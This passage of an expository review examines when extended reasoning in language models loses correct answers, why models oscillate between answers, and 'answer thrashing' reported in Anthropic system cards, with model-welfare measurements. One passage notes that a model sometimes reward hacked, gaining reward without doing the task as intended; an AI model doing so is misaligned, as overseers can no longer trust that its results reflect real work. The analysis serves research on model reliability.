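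Luck can still affect this measurement, because it starts from points where the forced answer is correct. A pure guesser selected this way would lose 75 points. Lucky answers should, if anything, inflate the loss, so a loss of 3.6 points suggests that few of these 379 answers were lucky. That makes sense for problems with free-form answers and only a few checks per trace.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how easily the model's commitment to an answer could be changed. At 90 of these points, they inserted a sentence in which the model seems to find an error and names a wrong answer as the correct one. When they forced an answer immediately afterward, it was correct in only 32.2% of cases. But when they let the model continue thinking, it ended on the correct answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. A forced answer can therefore show a model abandoning the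 correct answer even though it would have returned to it later in the same trace.

In a separate experiment they counted losses over whole traces, which is closer to what H measures. The same model wrote eight new traces for each of the 367 harder problems in the set, 2,936 in all:

| | Ended correct | Ended wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct at some check in the first 2,048 tokens | 1,989 | 100 |
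| Not correct at any of those checks | 249 | 598 |

The 100 traces in the top right are 3.4% of the total. Again, they are concentrated in a few problems, with the ten worst producing 40% of them. Five problems had this outcome in at least five of their eight traces. Zhou and colleagues used one trace per problem and found rates between 1.9% and 3.4% for five other models, each with at most 8 billion parameters.

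### Why 3% and not 22% or 33%

Both rates count traces out of the whole test, so the difference between them more likely comes from how often each study checks for a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues check for an early correct answer at most four times per trace, while Caldarella and colleagues check after every line, or about 125 times per trace on GPQA. More frequent checks can only add cases, because each check is another chance to catch a correct answer that doesn't last. When Zhou and colleagues halved the spacing to 256 tokens on a set of 240 traces, the count rose from 5 to 7. When they instead required two correct checks in a row, the count fell from 10 to 8 of 367 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 9 to 3 of 262 for a 7-billion-parameter model. These counts are small, but most of the larger model's "lost" answers had appeared only briefly.

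A looser count also gives a higher rate. In 40 of the 367 single traces (10.9%), the forced answer went from correct to wrong at some point. Most of these traces returned to the correct answer before the end.

The rate also depends on the kind of question. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how often, after a correct answer at one stopping point in a trace, the answers at later stopping points are wrong. For all five models, this was more frequent on GPQA (6.0% to 19.5%) than on the 500 mathematics problems (1.6% to 5.2%). Models are more likely to guess correctly on a multiple-choice test, and they may also be less able to verify their answers to its science questions. On the 2026 AIME the rates were 0.8% to 9.6%, which makes the 33.3% for the 2025 AIME look high, though the two quantities are not the same.

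Difficulty by itself seems to explain less. On a set of olympiad problems where the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 48.8%, the rate was 3.8%. The 4,096-token limit doesn't seem to hide many losses. The rate was 3.3% with 16,384 tokens and 2.5% when Zhou and colleagues cut the same traces at 4,096. They also tested the 2024 AIME and found no losses in 120 traces, but only 12 of those had a correct early answer to lose.

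Nobody appears to have run both procedures on the same traces, so we can't tell how much of the gap each cause explains. For mathematics, a loss rate of a few per cent has better support than 33%. For GPQA, the 22.1% is best treated as an upper estimate, because it includes an unknown share of correct answers reached by luck. My reading of the evidence would be wrong if large models lose correct answers on hard science questions far more often than small models do on mathematics, and no study here rules that out.

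The oracle gains differ in the same way. In Zhou and colleagues' test, an oracle that picked the best checkpoint in each trace gained 1.8 points with the smaller model (two of 110 traces) and 2.5 points with the larger (two of 80). These gains are rough because they rest on so few traces, but both are far below 22 points.

### Losses against repairs

H counts the correct answers that a model loses by thinking further, but not the wrong answers that it fixes. Of the 2,936 traces above, 100 lost a correct answer, while 249 ended correct after failing every early check. Even Qwen3, which had a harmful rate of 22.1% on GPQA, scored 55.8% there with reasoning and 37.0% without it.

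Nguyen and colleagues found a benefit for all their models, but its size depended on the task. Compared with answering at once, full thinking added 29 to 45 points on mathematics and science, 12 to 19 on programming, and only 3 to 8 on two tests of factual accuracy. When thinking adds so little, even a modest loss rate cancels much of the gain. For one model, the oracle's lead over full thinking was also widest on the factual tests, at 19 points, but one of those tests asks yes-or-no questions, which random guessing gets right half the time.

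A falling accuracy curve isn't enough to show that thinking has turned harmful. Such curves often average over the traces still running at each length, and traces on easy questions finish first. If three of four running traces have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the running traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from changes of answer between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and found that the traces that kept going improved on balance. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among running traces fell by 8.3 points. Traces finishing lowered it by 16.8 points, while changes of answer within traces raised it by 8.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, changes of answer raised accuracy by 20.0 points.

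Losses and repairs can be weighed against each other at any point in a trace. Let c be the probability that the model's current answer is right, ℓ the chance of losing a right answer by going on, and r the chance of repairing a wrong one. Going on improves expected accuracy if

> (1 − c) × r > c × ℓ

The table of 2,936 traces gives rough values for both rates. ℓ is 100 out of 2,089, or 4.8%, and r is 249 out of 847, or 29%. The two sides are then equal at c = 0.86, so if we ignore the extra tokens used, this small model should keep thinking on these problems until it is about 86% sure of its answer. The threshold would be lower on a task where repairs are rarer or losses more common, which may well be true of the factual tests.

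## Why models go back and forth, and whether it helps

When a model goes back and forth, it usually keeps arriving at the same answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined about 9,400 traces from three open models with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Another language model marked every sentence in which the reasoning model arrived at an answer and could plausibly have stopped. In 84 to 89% of traces, all the marked sentences gave the same answer, even though these traces contained 5 to 9 marked sentences on average. Only 3 to 4% of traces had three or more different answers, and these contained 17 to 27 marked sentences.

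The answers that Datta and colleagues forced from models changed far more often, in about four out of five traces on numeric questions. But forcing also picks up guesses that the model never writes down, while Cheng and colleagues left out tentative suggestions such as "maybe the answer is X". An explanation therefore has to cover both the common case, in which a model keeps checking an answer it never changes, and the cases in which it does change its answer.

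### Rewards that ignore length

A reward for the final answer alone reinforces useless checks along with useful steps. It can also favour more checking, because another round raises the expected reward whenever it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to change a right one. The division by length that Liu and colleagues criticised also encourages switching, because it favours failing after wandering between candidate answers over failing quickly.

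Evidence from actual training runs is mixed. Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made one model use the word "wait" much more often and another stop using it. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that changes of approach did not become more frequent in three small models trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero. But those models had only 750 tokens for each mathematics problem, which left little room for extra checks.

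A reward that treats all questions alike also can't explain why a model answers one question and stops, but re-checks its answer to a different question six times. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect that such rewards encourage self-checking, but their experiments examine something that varies between questions.

### A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning

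A model leans towards an answer before it starts to reason. Dang and colleagues call this an internal bias, and propose that the model re-checks more when its reasoning reaches a different answer. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 counts the letter r in "strawberry", its first guess is 2. Its reasoning finds 3, and it then re-checks the word repeatedly.

For each question, the researchers collected 64 answers given without reasoning and compared them with the final answer. They measured conflict as the average numerical difference or, for multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that differed. Across three models and three sets of questions, traces were 21 to 43% longer for the half of the questions with more conflict than for the other half.

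Hard questions could produce both bad guesses and long traces, but on letter counting and logic puzzles, the models reached their first answer after about the same number of tokens whatever the level of conflict, and the extra text came afterwards. The AIME results are harder to interpret because guesses there were almost never right, so "conflict" mostly means numerical distance. If guesses tend to be small numbers, any problem with a large answer will show a large conflict.

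Dang and colleagues also ran two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model. In the first, they deleted the question from the input as soon as the model had written an answer. This shortened the text after that point by 31 to 53%. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on the harder tests, mainly because traces that had been stuck repeating the same lines now finished. The shorter text is weak evidence that the first guess matters, because a model that can't see the question has less to check against, whether or not it made a guess. The length gap between high-conflict and low-conflict problems on the 2024 AIME also fell from 43% to 12.5%, which is better evidence.

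In the second experiment they planted guesses. They trained the model on 50 rewordings of a statement that gave the answer to a letter-counting question, and then asked that question:

| Content of the training statements | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers to other questions | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Wrong answer to this question | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Right answers to other questions | 600.8 | 67.0% |
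| Right answer to this question | 412.1 | 76.6% |

The first two rows cover questions where the model's own guesses had been close to its final answer, and the last two cover those where they had been far off. Compared with their controls, planted wrong answers made the traces 28% longer and planted right answers made them 31% shorter. I put more weight on this result than on the others because only the guess changed. However, it comes from one model and one simple task, and a planted answer works much like a memorised one.

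Dang and colleagues looked at attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the model's current computation, to see how a first guess could still matter after pages of reasoning. When the model wrote a word like "wait", the weight on the question rose to more than four times its usual level. They think this brings the first guess back. It may, but carefully checking an answer would also involve looking at the question again.

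### Rumination and questions with missing information

Marjanović and colleagues divide R1's traces into a long first attempt and a series of mostly shorter cycles that reconsider it. In some cycles, the model follows a new approach to the end. In others, which the researchers call rumination, it goes back over something it has already checked. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 quickly got the total of 3 bolts, then considered three times what "half that much" might refer to.

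In another trace, rumination accompanies a real conflict between answers. The problem is to count the ways to seat eight people around a table so that three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, sit together. R1 treated the three as a block and got 120 × 6 = 720 arrangements, which is correct. Then it fixed Pierre's seat, put the other two on either side of him and got 2 × 120 = 240. That count misses the arrangements with Pierre at one end of the trio. He can be in any of three positions within it, so the full count is 3 × 240 = 720. In the 13th cycle R1 got 240 again, and the trace includes the question of which answer was correct. In the 20th it got 480. The disagreement between the two written calculations is enough to explain this without a hidden first guess. R1 kept redoing the calculations, although it needed to find out why they differed.

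On harder mathematics problems, R1 repeated more five-word sequences and used a less varied vocabulary. Part of the increase in repetition may be due to length, because longer texts tend to repeat more phrases. Across four kinds of task, though, the amount of repetition did not rise and fall with the time R1 spent reconsidering.

Models should be especially prone to this kind of loop when a question is missing information, since no answer can pass a check against the question. If the plank problem didn't give the length of the pieces, a model could assume 3 metres, doubt the assumption, try 2 metres and go back to 3, all without a mistake in arithmetic. It would have to recognise that the question has no definite answer. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models on tasks that included recognising unanswerable questions, and found that thinking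 made almost no difference to accuracy on that task. The paper did not measure whether the models went back and forth on these questions.

### Leaving an approach too early

Underthinking involves new ideas, whereas rumination goes over old ones. To measure it, Wang and colleagues calculated how much of a wrong response comes after its first promising line of thought. If response i has T_i tokens and that line of thought ends at token P_i, the score is

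> the average of 1 − P_i / T_i over all wrong responses, with P_i = T_i if no line of thought was promising

The ellipse trace described earlier scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. R1 averaged 0.59 on the GPQA science questions and 0.37 on the 2024 AIME. A high score does not prove that switching caused the failure, because a model that cannot finish a promising idea will also move on to another.

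Wang and colleagues therefore made switching harder and checked whether accuracy improved. Their method requires no training. During the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, they subtracted 3 from the score z_v of words such as "alternatively", which divides the odds of such a word by e³, or about 20. On the 2024 AIME, with 32 responses per problem, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview, from 61.4% to 64.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model of the R1 family, and from 73.8% to 74.8% for R1 itself. This suggests that some switches prevent correct answers, but apparently not many in R1, the strongest of the three models.

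The accuracy gains don't match the number of switches removed. On the AIME problems, QwQ's switching words fell from 16.1 to 13.9 per response, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. On GPQA they fell from 21.1 to 7.3, but accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Perhaps most switches are harmless and a few badly timed ones lower accuracy. Simply telling R1 to complete every idea didn't work, and its AIME accuracy fell to 72.4%.

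### Directions in the model that control backtracking

Researchers can also try to change backtracking by editing the model's activations. They average the activations from shortly before the model backtracks and subtract the average over the text in general. They then add the resulting vector, often called a direction, to the activations while the model writes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used this method to control backtracking in two smaller models of the R1 family.

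Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, then asked where such a direction comes from. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, along with the base model it started from. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's traces and computed a direction from its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the reasoning turned back. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model had no such effect. The direction doesn't directly raise the score of "wait". It seems the base model already computed some relevant signal, and later training taught the model to turn back in response to it.

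This signal is only part of the mechanism. It was often active where the model did not backtrack, and absent in some places where it did. Adding random noise to the activations also made "wait" more frequent, but the increase was smaller.

The signal may be related to confidence. At each answer in a trace, Cheng and colleagues added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read off the probabilities of the digits. They then computed a direction from low-confidence to high-confidence answers. Adding it lowered the probability of a next word like "wait" or "but" by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. Lower confidence therefore seems to cause backtracking. A direction computed from final and earlier answers controlled backtracking about as well but barely changed the model's stated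 confidence. In ordinary traces, stated confidence correlates only weakly with stopping (0.22 within a trace, where the highest possible value was 0.57), so other influences must matter too. A conflicting first guess might work by lowering confidence, but neither group tested that link.

### Two shapes of trajectory, and what a return means

Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split traces into pieces that each contain an answer, and to label how each piece relates to earlier ones, such as checking, correcting or going back. They used these labels to draw a graph of each trace, with one point per distinct answer, and combined the graphs of similar questions. Traces with at least three answers had one of two typical shapes, depending mainly on the model.

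In the first shape, the Explorer, the model moves between several answers, any of which may be right, and sometimes returns to one it had dropped. The largest model tested, a Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, worked this way. In the second shape, Late Landing, the early answers are usually wrong, and the model corrects itself step by step until it reaches its final answer, which it then checks repeatedly. Two smaller Qwen3 models and a 70-billion-parameter model of the R1 family did this.

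Continuing to reason lowered accuracy much more for the Explorer. On a set of date calculations, the 235-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% when it had to answer after eight pieces of its trace, but 52.9% with the full trace. Qwen3-32B, a Late Landing model, scored 84.8% and 83.8% under the same conditions. The shapes may also be rare outside tasks like this one, since Cheng and colleagues found three or more answers in only 3 to 4% of traces from other models.

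Zhang and colleagues suggest that a return makes an answer more credible, much as it would if two separate attempts had reached it. A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and a wrong attempt lands on one of m equally likely wrong answers. If two independent attempts agree, the probability that they are right is

> p² / (p² + (1 − p)² / m)

With p = 0.4 and m = 10, agreement between two attempts raises the probability that the answer is correct from 40% to 82%, because two wrong attempts would rarely give the same answer. If there is only one tempting wrong answer (m = 1), agreement lowers the probability to 31%.

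Attempts within one trace are not independent, because the model can see everything it has written. If the second attempt copies the first, returning to the same answer adds no evidence. In the seating problem, R1 returned to 240 by fixing a person's seat again, and repeated its mistake. If it had reached 720 by fixing Pierre's seat and counting all three of his positions, the agreement would have been much stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that stopping the 235-billion-parameter model at such returns, in addition to using another stopping rule, shortened its output without lowering accuracy on the date task. So returns seem to carry some information on that task.

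### Do spontaneous changes of approach help?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of approach in more than a million traces. Their models were two from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The smallest worked on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded board to free one car. The other two did only mathematics. The researchers tested the models every 50 steps of training, with eight responses per problem at each of four levels of randomness.

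A trace counted as having a shift only if it contained a phrase such as "wait", "scratch that" or "I misread" and GPT-4o found a real revision after it, such as a new method or a rejected candidate. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. On 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human judges 90% of the time, although the humans often disagreed with one another. The shifts were not entirely spontaneous, because the model had instructions on the crosswords to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed.

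Only 6.3% of the traces contained a shift. The smallest model was right in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of those without. This comparison is misleading because 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. In mathematics alone, 2.6% of traces had a shift, and accuracy was 14.4% with one and 32.7% without. The difference shrank to about 8 percentage points when comparing traces on the same problem. For crosswords, the paper's tables contradict each other on whether shifts went with higher or lower accuracy, and the difference between traces on the same clue was not statistically clear.

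The researchers also defined a stricter "aha moment", based on DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero. To qualify, a problem had to be one that earlier versions of the model almost always failed and rarely shifted on, and the current version's traces with a shift had to be more accurate than its traces overall. Only 1.79% of samples qualified. Shifts did not become useful later in training. In mathematics, they were associated with lower accuracy at every level of randomness.

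R1 showed the same pattern, with 20.4% of its mathematics answers correct after a shift and 54.3% correct without one. But both scores are surprisingly low for R1, which got 92.5% on the hardest level of the same problem set in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The instructions set a limit of 750 tokens, far fewer than R1 normally writes, so changing approach could easily have left too few to finish. The rate of shifts in R1 is also uncertain, because the main text gives it as no more than 0.25% and the detailed results as about 5%.

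Even the 8-point difference doesn't show that shifts do harm. Suppose a model changes approach only when it runs into trouble, which happens in 20 of 100 traces. Those 20 would be right 10% of the time if the model kept its approach and 20% of the time if it changed. The other 80 go smoothly, and 90% of them end with the right answer. Traces with a shift would then be right 20% of the time and traces without one 90%, even though each shift doubled the chance of a right answer.

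These shifts account for few correct answers. In mathematics, 2.6% of the smallest model's traces contained a shift, and 14.4% of those ended in a correct answer. Shifts can therefore account for correct answers in at most 0.4% of its mathematics traces.

### Why prompted reconsideration can still help

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then prompted a second attempt. After the normal response they queried the model again with the same settings and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For the smallest model, accuracy in mathematics rose from 0.322 to 0.406. Of 320,000 pairs of responses, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On crosswords there was almost no net gain, with 5,380 changes for the better and 5,004 for the worse. The last two columns below follow from these counts and the accuracies:

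| Model and task | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

In the first row, the second attempt was as likely to lose a right answer as to correct a wrong one. It still helped, because the model had about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. On crosswords, the model lost most of its few right answers, so the second attempt was close to a fresh guess. Llama got worse, so the paper's claim of reliable improvement doesn't hold for all the models it tested.

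Prompting a model to reconsider can also help in traces where it would not have shifted on its own. In the smallest model's mathematics traces, shifts were less common when the model was uncertain, as measured by the average entropy −Σ p log p of its next-token probabilities, but the prompted attempt helped this model most in those cases. In a separate test with three other wordings of the prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a right second answer by 2.2 to 2.5. Entropy had no clear effect for the 7-billion-parameter model and the opposite effect for Llama, so uncertainty is not a dependable guide to when a model should reconsider.

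A second attempt also gives the model a new allowance of tokens. All the wordings asked the model to reconsider, so the experiment can't separate the effect of doubt from that of more computation. For models limited to 750 tokens, the extra computation could matter a lot.

Models that write long traces have already done much of this reconsidering. When Cheng and colleagues added their confidence direction partway through a trace, the models wrote about 4 fewer answers and 1,300 fewer tokens on average. Subtracting it added almost 5 answers and up to 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case. This is better evidence about spontaneous re-checking than a comparison of traces with and without shifts, because the researchers changed how much the models re-checked. A second attempt may well help a small model that has made one short attempt, but these 32-billion-parameter models seem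 to gain little from stating and checking the same answer a few more times.

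## Answer thrashing: when a memorised answer competes with a computed one

Dang and colleagues' experiment with planted answers suggests that a remembered answer can keep a model re-checking a calculation that contradicts it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a much more extreme case. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) During training, the model more than once calculated the area of a triangle correctly as 24, but it kept writing 48 and finally gave that as its answer.

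### The triangle problem

When the published excerpt begins, the model has already reduced the problem to one equation for the area S:

> −½ S = −12

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model first writes 48 and puts a tick beside it. Then it multiplies −12 by −2, gets 24 and accepts that. But it gives 48 cm² as its final answer.

The rest of the published trace contains no new geometry. The model writes that it keeps writing 48 "by accident", then gives 48 as the answer again. It apologises, repeats 48, objects in capitals and writes 24. It writes that a demon may have possessed it and considers accepting 48 just to move on. Near the end, it writes that it will type 48 in its response because its fingers are possessed. In the closing lines, which appear to be the reply, the model multiplies the equation by −2 again and gets 24, but in the next sentence it gives the area as 48,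 in the box for the final answer.

In the published lines, 24 usually comes after a written-out multiplication, and 48 usually comes after a phrase that announces an answer, such as "the answer is". Such a phrase leads to 24 only when the model has just objected to 48. Anthropic cut the transcript for publication, so this is a small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that announcing an answer triggers 48 and writing out the arithmetic triggers 24.

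Forced answering might miss this conflict completely. It would cut the trace after a correct multiplication and add "the answer is", the kind of phrase that tends to come before 48. The answer trajectory could then be 48 from beginning to end, even though the model had reached 24 in its reasoning.

### A wrong answer key

Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems where the label, the answer that training treats as correct, was wrong. The label for the triangle problem was 48, so training gave higher rewards to responses that ended in 48.

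DeepSeek's formula for the advantage shows how strong such a push can be, although Anthropic's method may differ. Suppose the model writes 16 responses, of which 15 end in 24 and one ends in 48. If the label is wrongly set to 48, the response ending in 48 gets an advantage of about +3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. Every token in the rewarded response gets the same +3.9, including any correct algebra before the 48.

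This training need not damage the model's algebra, because thousands of correctly labelled problems reward the same steps. The easiest thing to learn from the wrong label is probably that the answer to this problem is 48. The model would then have a general skill that leads to 24 and a specific association that leads to 48. Anthropic is fairly tentative about this, writing that the label "seems to have" set up a conflict between an internalised answer and correct reasoning.

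The model can write a number it has just rejected because the association and the calculation both affect the scores of 24 and 48 as possible next tokens. If the score for 48 is 2 points higher when the model is about to write the answer, the model will choose 48 over 24 about 88% of the time, even with 24 on the line above. It can't delete the 48, so it can only reject it afterwards. Language models also tend to repeat what is in their input, so each 48, even in a sentence that rejects it, may make another more likely.

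### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic used two tools to look for the memorised answer in this transcript, starting with an attribution graph. Researchers build one by breaking the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to be active for a recognisable idea or output. The graph estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the token the model wrote. Anthropic traced the 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. At least part of the push towards 48 therefore came before any reasoning, so an error in the written arithmetic can't fully explain it.

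The graph alone doesn't show that the model had memorised 48. The same feature might be active at the same point if the model had made a quick wrong guess from the question. Dang and colleagues found that models often make such guesses.

The second tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe their content in words. For a token in the problem statement, it produced descriptions like "Classic geometry problem recognition… the standard answer is 48." This suggests the model recognised a familiar problem. But an activation oracle can produce a plausible description that is wrong, and Anthropic quotes only this example.

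The memorisation explanation is well supported for this one transcript. The wrong label is probably the best evidence, since it explains why the unwanted number was 48, and the results from the two tools are consistent with it. Anthropic doesn't report the most direct test, which would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model then answers 24.

A single striking transcript also can't show how often wrong labels cause thrashing. A model might memorise a wrong answer and give it without switching between answers, and a search for distressed reasoning would miss that case. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, the model still got most questions right after training on a wrong answer. So a model usually gives the calculated answer instead of the planted one, at least when no reward reinforces the planted one.

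### Variable names and other familiar sequences

Anthropic revised its explanation two months later. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports thrashing on variable names in code as well as on numerical answers. Anthropic concluded that wrong labels were not always the cause and that memorised sequences in general could lead to thrashing.

For example, suppose a program contains a variable called `total_cnt`, while most similar programs use `total_count`. A model that has seen `total_count` many thousands of times might keep writing it, even after concluding in its reasoning that this program needs `total_cnt`. This conflict involves no answer key and no calculation. The evidence for the broader explanation is weaker, though, because Anthropic infers memorisation from the kinds of text on which thrashing occurs and describes no attribution graph for a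 variable name.

Thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. Anthropic estimates that this was around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the older model. In most cases the model recovered and completed its task or gave the correct output. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as a list with no items. The triangle transcript, with the wrong number in the final box, is therefore an unusually bad outcome by Mythos Preview's standards.

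In both system cards, Anthropic expected thrashing to be very rare outside training. That is plausible for memorised answers, because users seldom ask the exact questions a model was trained on. It is less obvious for variable names, which appear in everyday programming.

Anthropic has since reported one exception. In June, it described early prototypes of a safeguard for Claude Mythos 5 that changed the model's capabilities while it was running, to limit its help with developing other language models. The prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of the model, which Anthropic called "qualitatively similar" to answer thrashing. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress, and Anthropic later replaced it with one that sends such requests to a less capable model. The comparison is hard to judge without published transcripts. If it is accurate, memorisation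 is not the only thing that can push a model's output away from its reasoning.

### Emotion-related features and model welfare

Anthropic discusses thrashing under "model welfare", the question of whether a model has experiences or interests that matter morally. It does so partly because of the model's distressed language and partly because of its activations. In Opus 4.6, a feature related to panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. A feature for self-deprecating remarks about errors was active in many of the episodes, and a feature for frustration was active in some.

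None of these features is specific to thrashing. Anthropic estimates that the panic feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, roughly 15 times the implied rate of thrashing. It often appeared in long traces with no expressions of distress. The frustration feature was also active when the model got stuck on an integral and derived only that I = I.

Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's activations over 40 thrashing episodes. Representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong word, stayed high while the thrashing continued, and returned to normal when the model recovered. Representations of "calm", "content" and "safe" did the opposite.

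These measurements don't show that the model feels anything, since a model probably needs some representation of frustration just to write frustrated text. In discussing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) cautions that its emotion measurements also respond to surface wording and context. Anthropic assumes that if the model experiences its human-like expressions of distress at all, it experiences them as distress, but says its tests don't address whether the model experiences them.

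In interviews, Anthropic also asked Opus 4.6 about thrashing. One copy of the model replied that, if it has any experience, a conflict between what it computes and what it is compelled to do would be a candidate for "genuinely bad experience". Anthropic considers such interviews an imperfect method. It had shown drafts of its findings to some of the copies it interviewed, so the reply may partly reflect Anthropic's own description.

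Watching for distress also has practical uses. In Mythos Preview, representations of negative emotions sometimes rose before the model reward hacked, which means getting a reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic used signs of distress to find and fix poorly framed training tasks. Searching for thrashing could similarly help developers find wrong labels.

### Why ordinary oscillation is different

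The triangle case shows that a model can write out the right answer, and even explicitly reject the wrong one, while another process determines its final output. One well-documented example is enough to show that this can happen, but it is weak evidence about why models usually go back and forth. Anthropic's later system cards suggest that most of those cases are different.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) contains a transcript that looks much like thrashing. On a probability problem, the model changes its answer 30 times, mostly between 1/3 and 2/5, with many exclamations. But both answers are defensible, and the trace includes an argument for each: 2/5 uses more of the problem's setup, while 1/3 fits better with the assumption that the problem is well posed. A clearer question might have ended the oscillation, whereas the triangle problem was already clear enough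 for the model to solve.

Anthropic measures this kind of behaviour as "sustained uncertainty", which requires the model to commit to an answer and then change its mind at least ten times in one response. In the later stages of training, the rate never exceeded 4% for Opus 5 but passed 10% early on for Claude Opus 4.8. Even 4% is 400 times the rate of thrashing in Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and a long thrashing episode could presumably count as sustained uncertainty too. Still, a gap this large suggests that thrashing accounts for few of these cases. A memorised answer could contribute to some of the others less directly, for instance by making the model doubt a correctly computed answer without ever replacing that answer in the output.

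By September the rate had fallen further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the lowest rate of sustained uncertainty among the models it compares. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the welfare assessment of their successors.

In the September results, responses that changed answer many times were also three to five times as likely to express distress. Anthropic estimates that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1% of the distress. It doesn't say whether a wrong label counts as a broken task, but if it does, wrong labels caused at most about 1% of the distress in these results. The rest arose on tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to verify, where a model may have no way to settle which answer is right.

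## Late switches that the reasoning does not support

A model that can't settle between two answers still has to end on one. It sometimes explains its final choice, but it can also switch answers without giving a reason.

### A test of justification

To test a switch, find the last place where the trace states the old answer and the first place where the trace or the reply states the new one. Then look in the passage between them for at least one of these:

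- a new fact, such as a condition in the question that the model had overlooked
- a new calculation
- a specific error in the earlier reasoning
- a reason to rule out the old answer

A late switch is unjustified unless the passage contains an argument from which the new answer follows, though that argument may rest on a false premise.

Suppose a coat costs 80 euros after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The answer is 100 euros, and the tempting wrong answer is 96. This trace passes:

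> 20% of 80 is 16, so it cost 96 euros. But the discount was 20% of the old price, not of 80. So 80 is 80% of the old price, which was 100 euros.

This one fails, although it also ends on the right answer:

> 20% of 80 is 16, so it cost 96 euros. Let me read the question once more. Yes, that makes sense. The answer is 100 euros.

The plank trace's answer of four cuts follows from its reasoning, even though that reasoning wrongly counted a cut at 0 metres. In another transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated 24 but answered 48, which its reasoning does not support.

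In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) use a simpler criterion called answer drift, which is harmful overthinking judged by the answers stated in the trace. A program can detect drift with only an answer key, which makes it practical for training. When they rewarded the parts of a trace that led to a right answer and penalised the parts that led to a wrong one, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 58.1% to 59.5%. But drift includes the plank trace, even though that trace contains a reason for the switch, and it excludes the second coat trace, which has no such reason.

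A reader must use judgement to decide whether a switch is justified, especially when the model oscillates between answers. The reason for returning to an earlier answer may appear pages before the passage being assessed. It seems fair to count such a reason only if the passage refers to it.

### How often it happens

Nobody seems to have applied a test like this to a large set of traces, so the rate of unjustified late switches is unknown. Datta and colleagues counted flips, but their count doesn't measure this rate because they did not check whether the text gave reasons for the flips.

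Two related measurements suggest that the rate is low on ordinary mathematics problems. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every candidate answer in 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models. In over 90% of cases, the next candidate was the same as the one before or equally correct. They also cut some traces at a stated answer and let the model reply, and fewer than 0.5% of the replies gave a different answer. But this second test used only traces that ended correctly and stated the correct answer more than six times, where a switch is least likely.

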